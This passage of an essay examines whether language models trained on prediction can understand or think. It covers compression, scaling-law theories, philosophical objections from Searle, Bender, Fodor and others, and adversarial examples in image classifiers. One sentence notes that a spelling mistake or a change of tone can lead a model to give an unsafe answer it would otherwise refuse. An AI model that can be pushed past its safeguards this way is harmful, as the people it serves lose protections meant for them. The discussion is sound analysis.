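The argument is stronger because any predictor can also serve as a compressor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains the standard method, arithmetic coding. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the token that actually comes next, divides that part in the same way for the following token, and continues to the end of the text. If the model gave the first token a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/4, the remaining interval has a width of 1/8, and specifying a number inside it takes about three bits, the sum of the two surprises (one bit and two bits). Anyone with the same model can use the number to retrace the divisions and recover the text exactly.

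The compressed file is therefore about as long as the model's total surprise, and any reduction in loss shortens it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that how well the method compresses depends almost entirely on how good the predictions are.

Compression seems related to understanding because a short description of many facts usually exploits something they have in common. A table of the planets' positions on every night for a century is long, while the law of gravity and a set of starting positions are short. An ideal predictor that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s makes the idea exact. It combines the predictions of every possible program, and gives each program q an initial weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Short programs therefore start with much more weight than long ones. If S(x) is the probability that the combination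 gives to some data x, then

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

Suppose a 1,000-bit program gives the true probabilities for some data. Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 1,000 bits more in total than someone who had that program from the start, however much data arrives. In the long run, it must therefore predict almost as if it had found the program. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because that would require trying every possible program.

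Ordinary networks offer no such guarantee, and they can compress well without much knowledge of the subject. Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, the DeepMind model from the previous section, on small patches of photographs and on recordings of speech. Although it had trained mainly on text, it compressed the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla had evidently become good at finding regularities in whatever data came before and continuing them. That skill is impressively general, but it would be odd to say that Chinchilla understood the photographs.

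### A table or a rule?

Addition shows why a network of limited size might learn a real rule. There are a million whole numbers from 0 to 999,999, so a table of the sums of every pair has 10^12 entries. Each answer takes 21 bits to store, so the table fills about 2.6 terabytes. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 0.35 terabytes at two bytes each. Even without duplicates such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, the table would be almost four times the size of the network.

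Column addition needs 200 rules, one for each pair of digits with or without a carried 1 (10 × 10 × 2), plus the instruction to work from right to left. For example, one rule is "7 + 8 with a carry gives 6, carry 1". These rules can add any two sixty-digit numbers, whereas a table of the answers would need 10^120 entries.

A table can still be the better choice for a small problem. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers of up to two digits, and by Gwern's earlier guess, a table of those sums takes up less space than a general procedure. A network trained only on them might therefore do best to memorise them. With numbers of up to three digits, there are a million sums, and the general procedure takes up less space than the table.

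The table also doesn't help with new cases. A network that has memorised a million six-digit sums has only a millionth of the table. On any other sum it has to guess, with a loss of around 20 bits, while a network that has learned the rule has almost no loss.

Varied data should therefore favour general rules over memorised answers. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 0.14 terabytes, and it trained on about 6 terabytes of text, so it could store some passages word for word but nowhere near all of them. Learning one procedure that covers thousands of cases frees up room for everything else. Gwern expects networks to learn memorised answers and superficial cues first, and to move on to general procedures only when the data become too varied for these shortcuts to work. In one set of video games he mentions, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each level separately and got worse at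 others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. Researchers have also observed small networks switching from memorised sums to a rule, as a later section describes.

However, a network can also learn a shortcut that is neither a complete table nor a perfect rule, like the student in the first section who estimated a sum and worked out only its last digit. Suppose a network gets the first three digits and the last digit of a seven-digit answer right. Guessing the other three digits leaves a loss of about 10 bits, half of the original 20. If such a sum appears once in every million characters, replacing the shortcut with the full rule would reduce the average loss by another 0.00001 bits per character. Training therefore pushes the network only weakly towards the rule, and many other regularities compete for the same parameters.

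*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that many kinds of computation go into producing text, so a model must contain those computations to predict it. This claim is too strong, because a model only has to arrive at the same answers, and it can often get most of them in other ways.

### From perfect to imperfect prediction

Gwern concludes that for ideal prediction, "nothing less than true understanding will suffice". An ideal predictor would give each possible continuation its true probability, leaving only the irreducible loss. A model that did this for everything people write would understand in the least demanding sense, because it could answer new written questions as well as people do. It would not strictly need an internal model of anything, since a table of unlimited size could predict just as well. The argument that such a predictor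 must contain rules depends on it having limited storage.

Real models fall short of the ideal, and their average shortfall says little about rare cases. Let ε be a model's average excess loss over the ideal, and suppose that one kind of text makes up a fraction f of the data. No model can do better on average than the true probabilities, so an excess on one kind of text cannot be offset by a negative excess on another. The model's excess loss on this kind of text is therefore at most

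ε / f

If a model's loss averages 0.01 bits per character above the ideal, the model can be at most 0.1 bits per character worse than ideal on text that makes up a tenth of the data. For text that makes up a millionth, the limit is 10,000 bits per character, which is too high to rule out any failure. So even if the last bits are deepest, as claimed, a model can reach a very low loss and still fail many hard cases if those cases barely affect the loss.

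Gwern also compared models with people, and asked how anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicts every string as well as a person does. The estimate of 0.7 bits falls within the range of 0.6 to 1.3 that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, obtained in 1951 by having people guess upcoming letters. In compression tests by Delétang and colleagues, the fairly small 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reduced a large file of Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its size, or about 0.71 bits per character. The comparison favors the model, because the file contains a lot of predictable formatting code and Llama 2 may have trained on many of the same articles. Still, hardly anyone would say that this model understood everything a person does.

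*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports a more direct test. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses about the next token in passages from the web and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even a network with 125 million parameters beat every one of the participants. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses, over about five hours, and did no better than the rest. The gap narrowed considerably for tokens that were whole words, so unfamiliar word fragments may explain part of it.

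The same people could write more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, even when they differ only in details that don't affect coherence. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better than people by storing more general knowledge, and may still be poor at planning.

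These results show that average performance is far too easy a test of understanding. Knowing how often words occur helps a model predict nearly every token, while understanding what happens to ice cream in a freezer helps with very few. The results don't refute Gwern, though, because he wrote about matching people on every string, not just on average.

Comparisons between models provide the best evidence that lower loss still goes with greater ability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that models' benchmark scores rose roughly linearly with how well the models compressed text. This suggests that imperfect prediction brings partial ability, and that a model can become useful without coming close to ideal prediction. The result doesn't show whether the higher-scoring models reasoned better or simply knew more.

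Gwern had similar doubts in the 2020 essay, calling the pretraining thesis logically impeccable but comparing it to a magic trick. Many methods can solve any problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists. Models might stop improving at a poor level because their architecture couldn't handle abstraction. Or they might use all their capacity on surface detail, absorbing more and more facts without ever learning to reason.

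Gwern concluded from GPT-3 that the thesis worked in practice. Loss was still falling in November 2026, so the fears about saturation and a lack of text have not come true. But falling loss doesn't resolve the worry about endless facts, because learning more facts also lowers loss.

### Why loss falls smoothly

If models improve by acquiring separate facts and skills, one might expect loss to fall in jumps. Michaud and colleagues suggest that it does, but that the jumps are too small and numerous to see. They call each indivisible piece of knowledge or skill a quantum, and suppose that a network learns the most frequently used quanta first. They also assume that the frequency of use follows a power law, so that the k-th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)). After a network has learned n of them, its remaining reducible loss comes from all the rarer ones, and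 adding these up gives

L − E ∝ n^(−α)

where E is the irreducible loss. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, and loss follows a power law in size.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. On their theory, a network ten times larger has learned ten times as many quanta, but its reducible loss is only 17% lower, because 10^(−0.083) is about 0.83. This would largely resolve Ord's paradox, since a small fall in loss could accompany a large increase in what the model can do.

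The first test of the theory used an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each required a network to work out whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks appeared far more often than others. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while their average loss fell smoothly.

The pattern was less clear in real language, where Pythia's loss dropped abruptly at one model size on a few tokens but improved at several sizes on most. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens involves several quanta, though they admit that a gradual process without quanta might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters seemed to matter for predicting them. Many groups reflected a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group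 sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this result is compatible with the theory but supports it only weakly.

If the theory is right, lower loss mainly shows that the network has learned more quanta. A quantum can be an obscure fact or a method of reasoning, and the network learns it sooner or later depending only on how often it is useful. The last bits of improvement would then come from the rarest quanta, which aren't necessarily the deepest. General methods have an advantage because they apply to so many cases. Any single six-digit sum is too rare to be worth learning, but the rules for carrying apply to all of them. Michaud and colleagues treat quanta as independent, but suggest that it might be more realistic to let some depend on others. A method of reasoning that builds on many simpler skills would then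 be learned late even if it was often useful, which is closer to what Gwern expects.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, explain the smooth curve without separate skills. They start from the fact that words far apart in a text are only weakly related, and that it takes a lot of data to tell a weak relationship from chance. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β), and with P tokens of training text the random noise is about P^(−1/2). A network can therefore make use of context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If it uses the last n tokens well, its loss is within about n^(−γ) of the floor. Putting these together gives

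L − E ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The values of β and γ measured for a collection of simple stories give a predicted exponent of 0.185, and those for a set of Wikipedia articles give 0.141. Small networks trained on each collection improved at about the predicted rates. For the stories, ten times as much text should let a network use context from 3.7 times as far back.

On this account, more data lets a model use longer contexts, which it needs to remember who has died or follow an argument across a page. That fits Gwern's later stages well. Cagnetta and colleagues tested it only over a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, but Scheibner, Smith and Bialek found a similar pattern over much longer distances in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). Language models' predictions of ordinary web text were still improving slightly at 10,000 characters of context, whereas Shannon had thought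 that about 100 gave nearly all the available help. When Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model, its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly.

Earlier text can improve prediction just by revealing the topic and the author's favourite words, so a model that uses more of it doesn't always understand more deeply. Scheibner and colleagues consider an explanation of this kind and calculate that, for it to work, knowing the topic and style would have to leave less than half a bit of uncertainty per character, which seems unlikely. Some of the long-range improvement probably comes from following what the text says, though we can't tell from their measurements how much.

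Both theories trace the smooth curve to power laws already present in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found the same kind of curve in data without power laws. They generated a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, recorded walks that moved from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour, and trained small models, built like language models, to predict the next point. The next point depends only on the current one, so the task amounts to learning a table of probabilities. Loss still fell as a power law in both parameters and data, and the fit was about as good as for natural language. A smooth scaling curve is therefore not by itself a sign of understanding.

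To tell whether a fall in loss reflects depth or coverage, we have to look at which predictions improved, especially in cases unlike those in training. Sutskever has become less optimistic about such cases since he proposed the detective example. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". We would expect this if much of their progress in prediction came from wider coverage, because they would do best where training data was plentiful and worse elsewhere than their average loss suggests.

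## Are there reasons why machine learning could never think?

Sutskever regards poor generalisation as a research problem that better methods may solve. Other critics think that no machine learning method could solve it at any scale, because of what a network is or what it learns from. Some of their arguments imply that machines will fail at particular tasks, and anyone can check whether they do. Other arguments would apply even to a machine that answered every question perfectly.

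### Symbols without meaning

The best-known of these arguments is about meaning. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses programs by the AI researcher Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People infer, without being told, that he didn't eat it, and Schank's programs could make similar inferences.

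The philosopher John Searle imagined doing a computer program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing: background information, a story and some questions. He knows no Chinese, but he has a rulebook in English for matching the characters by their shapes. By following the rules, he answers the questions as well as a native speaker would, yet he still doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand the story either, and that it has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (meaning). The argument applies equally to a neural network, since a person could also do its calculations by hand.

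Many people reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Causal Map's *The Chinese Room, the Stochastic Parrot and the Anthill* compares Searle's demand to expecting a single water molecule to be wet. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

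This answer assumes that if something inside the man understood Chinese, he would understand it too, which isn't obvious. Someone who memorised a chess program and worked through its calculations could beat strong players without knowing any chess strategy, and it would be natural to credit the program for the wins. Intuitions about the man are also hard to trust at the scale of a modern network. GPT-3 does about 350 billion arithmetic operations per token, so a person doing one operation per second would take roughly 11,000 years to produce one token. Searle could reply that size and speed have nothing to do with meaning. He may be right, but he would then need to rely on more than how obvious the example seems.

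Searle thought that machines could think. He considered the brain a machine, and thought that another machine with the same causal powers could understand things too. In a commentary published with his article, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's brain cells one by one with chips that did the same job. Pylyshyn suggested that, on Searle's view, the person would probably keep talking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. No conversation could reveal the change, so the Chinese Room argument gives no reason to expect a machine without understanding to perform any worse.

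Emily Bender and Alexander Koller took more of a risk in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). *To Dissect an Octopus* traces their paper to a 2018 Twitter argument over whether a system can learn meaning from form alone. They defined form as the observable marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns and eventually impersonates one of them. It can keep up small talk, but when the other person faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

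Bender and Koller tried a similar request on GPT-2 and got useless answers, but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could fairly object that the internet contains far more about bears than the islanders' messages did. But then the octopus's failure depends on how much text it has read, not on a barrier between form and meaning.

Bender and Koller also argued that nobody could learn what Java programs do by reading the code without seeing any inputs or outputs. Models now practise programming by running code and receiving a score, and many also train on images, so they no longer learn from form alone. This is a good reply to Bender and Koller but not to Searle, who had already considered a robot with a camera and argued that the camera's signals would just be more meaningless symbols to the man in the room.

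A different reply is that meaning comes largely from how people use words. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill made this case for language models in 2022, arguing that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Most people know what "inflation" or "Julius Caesar" means without having touched either. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* also argues that language models have a way to map words onto meaning, though it grants that Searle was arguably right about the programs of 1980. Searle would call the numbers in a language model more syntax, so the dispute is over whether the right relations among symbols are enough for meaning.

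Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave skeptics their slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to meaning. As evidence, they pointed out that language models did well on tests of understanding by picking up accidental clues in the questions, as careful changes to the tests could show. They also argued that a language model's text can't be based on any model of the world, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a network can develop an internal structure that helps it predict the data even if nobody put it there. A later section describes experiments that looked for such structures.

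Bender has since told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*. Taken literally, this is false, because models do far better than random guessing, which would get a seven-digit answer right about once in nine million attempts. She may have meant that training rewards likely words rather than true ones. That was a fair description of GPT-3, but reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards correct answers directly.

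Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, wrote that even flawless performance of a task would not make a system intelligent. In a November interview, El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender repeated that there is no mind behind the text. Some AI leaders reply that people are stochastic parrots too. Bender answers, in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, that people reuse phrases because the phrases mean something to them and they want to communicate. That may be true, but it doesn't help predict what a model can do. Singal, in *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, reports that the researcher David Manheim complained that people keep repeating the slogan without specifying which argument they mean.

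### Thoughts made of parts

In 1988, Pylyshyn and the philosopher Jerry Fodor made an argument against neural networks that does predict failures. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. People can also think an unlimited number of new thoughts, which is called productivity. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* gives the example of the thought that Alexander the Great never visited a McDonald's. To explain these properties, Fodor proposed that thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts that keep their meaning when rearranged.

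Programs that manipulate symbols have this structure by design. A network need not have it, and might learn one sentence about dogs and cats without the other. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, you can form 100 million noun-verb-noun sentences, so learning them one at a time would be hopeless.

*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* illustrates the problem using a simple network that has to copy a binary number from its inputs to its outputs. If all the training examples are odd, the last digit is always 1, and the network doesn't reliably learn to copy a 0 there. It has separate weights for each position, so learning to copy one digit doesn't teach it to copy another. In the discussion that followed, the critic conceded that a network could in principle contain representations that can be combined, but doubted that gradient descent would find them unless the data forced it to. The critic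 thought training was more likely to produce representations in which similar things lie close together.

A reader objected that the same argument seemed to show that humans aren't generally intelligent, and asked what brains have that networks lack. The critic replied that a brain isn't a blank slate trained by gradient descent. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how networks learn, which researchers can test.

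Transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, do not share the copying network's main weakness. They use the same weights at every position, and a mechanism called attention lets one position fetch information from another. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the way a symbolic program looks things up in memory. But it adds that a better architecture alone doesn't solve the problem. Networks trained on perfectly systematic data can still fail to generalise systematically.

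Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed in 2023 that a different kind of practice can make up much of the difference. They gave a small transformer a long series of puzzles in which invented words changed meaning from one puzzle to the next. In one puzzle, "dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times". The network saw a few examples and had to interpret new combinations of the words. Memorising the meanings was useless, so it could improve only by getting better at combining parts. On new puzzles, with its parameters fixed, it did about as well as people, who got roughly four fifths of the answers right. It also made similar mistakes. But it did poorly on kinds of generalisation it hadn't practised, such as producing longer outputs than any in its training.

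Griffiths and colleagues think that language models acquire some of the same skill from ordinary training, because picking up a task from examples in the text is similar practice. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Larger models can combine concepts that have probably never appeared together, as in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers. But some of their behaviour is still piecemeal. For example, a spelling mistake or a change of tone can lead a model to give an unsafe answer it would otherwise refuse to give. People aren't perfectly systematic either, and they get lost in sentences with too many nested clauses.

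If a network succeeded, Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that it had merely implemented a symbol system. This reply protects their theory of thought but gives up the objection to machine learning, because a network that learns to implement a symbol system can think systematically. Lisikh overlooks this possibility in *The AI reasoning myth*, arguing that language models can't deduce anything because their architecture doesn't implement logical inference. A single brain cell doesn't implement it either, yet people can deduce things. Training determines what a network computes, within the limits set by its architecture.

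### Watching and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, has described the achievements of deep learning as curve fitting. He arranges questions on a ladder with three rungs, from lowest to highest: what tends to occur together, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. Without further assumptions, even an unlimited number of observations generally can't answer a question about interventions.

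Suppose half the patients in a hospital's records took a drug. Of those who took it, 80% recovered, compared with 40% of the rest. Perhaps the drug works. Or perhaps it does nothing, and the patients who took it were the milder cases, 80% of whom would have recovered anyway. Both explanations fit the records exactly:

P(recovery | drug) = 0.8

Now suppose a doctor gives everyone the drug. If it works, 80% of all patients recover. If it does nothing, 60% recover, the average of 80% and 40%. In Pearl's notation, P(recovery | do(drug)) is 0.8 or 0.6, respectively. With a million more records, we could estimate the 80% and 40% recovery rates more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which explanation was right.

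This theorem predicts failure only for a learner that has nothing but records like these. A language model also trains on text such as repair manuals and clinical trial reports, written by people who intervened and described what happened. Pearl acknowledged in 2023 that language models get around the restriction because their training text comes from authors who already have causal models of the world.

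Matej Zečević and colleagues objected in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that a model may only be repeating causal facts from its training text. That may explain a correct answer about smoking and cancer, but not correct answers about a newly invented machine, so questions about new machines are a better test. Even then, a model can sometimes intervene instead of inferring causes from observation. For example, an agent fixing a program can change one line, run the program and look at the result. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2023 that agents trained only to imitate an expert's recorded actions could learn a general strategy of experimenting first, which they then used to discover causal links absent from their training data. Pearl's theorem is a good reason to let machines experiment, but it doesn't limit machines that can already do so.

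### Inventing explanations

The physicist David Deutsch, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, argues that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticise them, not when they extrapolate from data. Darwin could not have derived evolution by natural selection from measurements of finches' beaks, and Einstein did not find general relativity by collecting examples of curved space. If their theories were not in the data, a machine that extracts patterns from data could not have found them there.

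Data alone don't determine a theory, but this is true for people too, and they still come up with theories. Training a network works by trial and correction, so the network doesn't derive anything from its data in the way Popper criticised.

Popper compared the growth of knowledge to natural selection, in which variation produces candidates and the environment eliminates most of them. Deutsch agrees that evolution creates knowledge, such as how to build a wing, without anyone understanding it. A reinforcement-learning system works in much the same way when it generates thousands of attempted proofs, rejects the faulty ones and learns from the rest.

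Deutsch would say that a wing is not an explanation. He holds that a good explanation has reach, meaning that it applies far beyond the problem that prompted it. If the argument is right, systems of the present kind won't come up with new explanatory theories, however many problems they solve. This prediction is worthwhile, provided that its supporters decide in advance what would count as a new explanation. Later sections discuss whether training can supply new concepts and whether AI's mathematical discoveries contain any.

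Deutsch believes machines could think, since a computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain. But he thinks programmers can't create a creative machine without a philosophical theory of creativity, which is still missing. Evolution produced creative people without such a theory, so it isn't clear why engineers must have one first.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the content of future discoveries, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. This is a good reason to distrust detailed timetables for AI, but it gives us no reason to think that only people can make the discoveries.

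### How much a child sees

LeCun's objection to scaling language models is that text contains too little of the world. He supports it with a comparison. A large language model might train on 20 trillion tokens, at about 3 bytes each:

20 × 10¹² × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second:

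16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A language model is trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but a small child has taken in nearly twice as much data through the eyes.

The exact ratio doesn't mean much. In an earlier version of his estimate, LeCun assumed ten times as much data per nerve fibre, which put the child about fifty times ahead. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human thought and behaviour run at only about 10 bits per second. At that rate, 16,000 hours come to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure. Much of what the eye sends is also redundant, because the view changes little from one moment to the next. LeCun answers that redundancy is useful, since a learner finds structure by predicting one part of its input from another.

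Measured in words, however, language models train on far more data than people do. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn their language from 10 million to 100 million words. Twenty trillion tokens are roughly 15 trillion words, at least 150,000 times as many. Models trained on human amounts of text have much weaker linguistic abilities. Seeing the world may explain part of this gap, but children born blind also learn to talk and to reason about objects. Touch and hearing must make up for some of what they miss, and the brain's innate structure probably helps too.

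Both comparisons suggest that children learn differently from language models, but neither shows that a language model can't acquire the same knowledge. A sentence can convey what a child takes months to notice, and the training text covers much that no child sees. LeCun's argument does make it reasonable to expect that models trained only on text will be weakest at physical skills, because people rarely write down how to keep a grip on a wet glass.

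This is a poor argument against machine learning in general. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so 16,000 hours arrive in just over half an hour. LeCun himself wants to train networks on video. Transformer describes his JEPA design, in which a network predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores details such as individual pixels. A robot running one version of JEPA moved objects it had never seen.

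Watching may not be enough either. A learner driver in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised practice, as Transformer points out, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. The learner also has years of experience moving around in the world. If that experience explains the difference, machines may need to get it themselves, but that would still mean training them on more data of the right kind.

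### A proof that learning is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues went further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), where they offered a mathematical proof that nobody can build human-like intelligence by machine learning in a practical amount of time. They imagined an engineer with ideal conditions: perfect data, any learning method and no errors in the equipment. The engineer can draw examples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation *s* and a suitable behaviour, and has to find a program A of limited size. The program needs to choose suitable behaviour only slightly more often than random guessing does:

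Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε

Here B(s) is the set of behaviours that suit a situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and ε is a small margin that must not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that a fast general method for this task would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, a class that includes many hard puzzles. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that existing AI systems are at best decoys that don't come close to a human mind.

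The proof's weak point is its assumption about D, the distribution of pairs of situations and behaviours. Michael Guerzhoy objected in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that this assumption is unjustified. The proof shows that no fast method works for every possible D, but an engineer who wants human-like behaviour only needs one that works for human behaviour.

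A short program can encrypt messages so well that no practical learner could predict its output from examples, and any method that could learn everything would have to learn this too. Human behaviour may be far easier to learn than encryption. According to Guerzhoy, anyone repairing the proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that such behaviour is hard to learn. They would also have to account for the learning system's inductive biases, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others. A system whose biases suit human behaviour could learn it quickly and still be unable to learn encryption.

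If the proof applied to human behaviour, no practical learner could reliably beat guessing in sufficiently complex situations. But the proof concerns how the difficulty grows with complexity, and doesn't specify how complex a situation has to be before learning fails, so it doesn't identify any task that a network of a given size can't learn.

### Whether the word matters

Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that machines already think. Masley uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is the experience of what it is like to be someone. Access consciousness means that information in one part of a mind is available to many other parts. Masley doesn't claim that AI has experiences, but argues that human thinking mostly doesn't depend on consciousness, that where it does, it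 depends on access consciousness, and that current models can replicate this.

This argument won't persuade someone who uses "thinking" to mean conscious thought, since Masley leaves experience out. It is a stronger challenge to people who accept that much human thinking is unconscious but assume a machine would need an inner observer to do the same. Masley traces that assumption to a picture of the mind as a private cinema, with a little version of oneself watching the film.

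Masley also denies that the dispute is merely about words. People who say that AI can't really think often conclude that it can't discover anything new, make plans or be dangerous. Bender and Inie worry about the opposite error, in which words like "reasoning" lead people to trust systems that don't deserve it. They recommend the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 advice that a programmer tempted to call a routine "UNDERSTAND" should name it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. Masley's rule covers both errors, because it treats using or avoiding a human word as misleading if that gives people the wrong idea of what a machine can do.

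*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) responds to a commentary in *Nature* that declared general intelligence had arrived. Salvaggio agrees that language models "certainly do things", but argues that engineers build them to produce the outward signs of intelligence, so treating those signs as evidence of intelligence is circular. This is a strong objection to tests of conversation, because developers train models to sound like people. It is much weaker when the evidence is a new proof or a working program, which has to be correct however human its style.

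## What kinds of patterns do networks find that people cannot see?

Networks can reach correct answers using evidence that no person would notice. The clearest examples come from image classifiers. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a faint, calculated change to a photograph could make an accurate network misclassify it, although people saw no difference. Researchers call such photographs adversarial examples, and most at first regarded them as a defect. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the networks were responding to real but cryptic patterns in ordinary photographs. These patterns help a network predict correctly, but people don't perceive them or can't readily state them.

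### Learning from the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained an ordinary network on it. They then took each training photograph, such as a picture of a dog, and chose a target class, such as "cat". They adjusted the pixels to make the network as confident as possible that the dog was a cat, while keeping the total change below a small limit ε:

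x′ = the image within ε of x that minimises L(x′, t)

Here x is the original photograph, t is the target class and L is the network's loss. The altered picture still looked like a dog, but the researchers labelled it "cat". After they did this to the whole collection, almost every label looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs.

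| Training photographs | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same target for every member of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, what a person could see in a picture was almost useless for predicting its label, so the new network had to learn mainly from the hidden changes. It learned to recognise real cats from them, so real photographs of cats must contain the same patterns. If the changes had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new one would have learned nothing useful from them.

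The version with fixed targets is a harder test. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network can do perfectly in training by learning to call anything that looks like a dog a cat, but that rule would get every ordinary photograph wrong. The network still got 43.7% right, so it must have relied heavily on the hidden patterns even though an easily visible rule was available. This result also answers an objection from Gabriel Goh, who found that a little visible information had leaked into the version with random targets. With fixed targets, visible information would lead the network to the wrong answer.

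A simplified calculation shows how a pattern can be reliable yet too faint for people to see. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 1,024 pixels. Suppose each number tends to be 0.05 standard deviations above a midpoint in pictures of cats and the same amount below it in pictures of dogs, and that the numbers vary independently. A guess based on one number would be right only 52% of the time, but a guess based on the sum of all 3,072 would be right 99.7% of the time. Lowering every number by 0.1 standard deviations, which a person would hardly notice, would turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern. Real pixels aren't independent, so real patterns are more complicated, but they can also be useful and fragile because they combine many weak clues.

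Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst small change an adversary could make to the image. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well. When the researchers rebuilt the training photographs to contain mainly the features used by a robust network, ordinary training on them produced a much more robust network than training on the originals. At least part of networks' vulnerability to these small changes therefore comes from the data.

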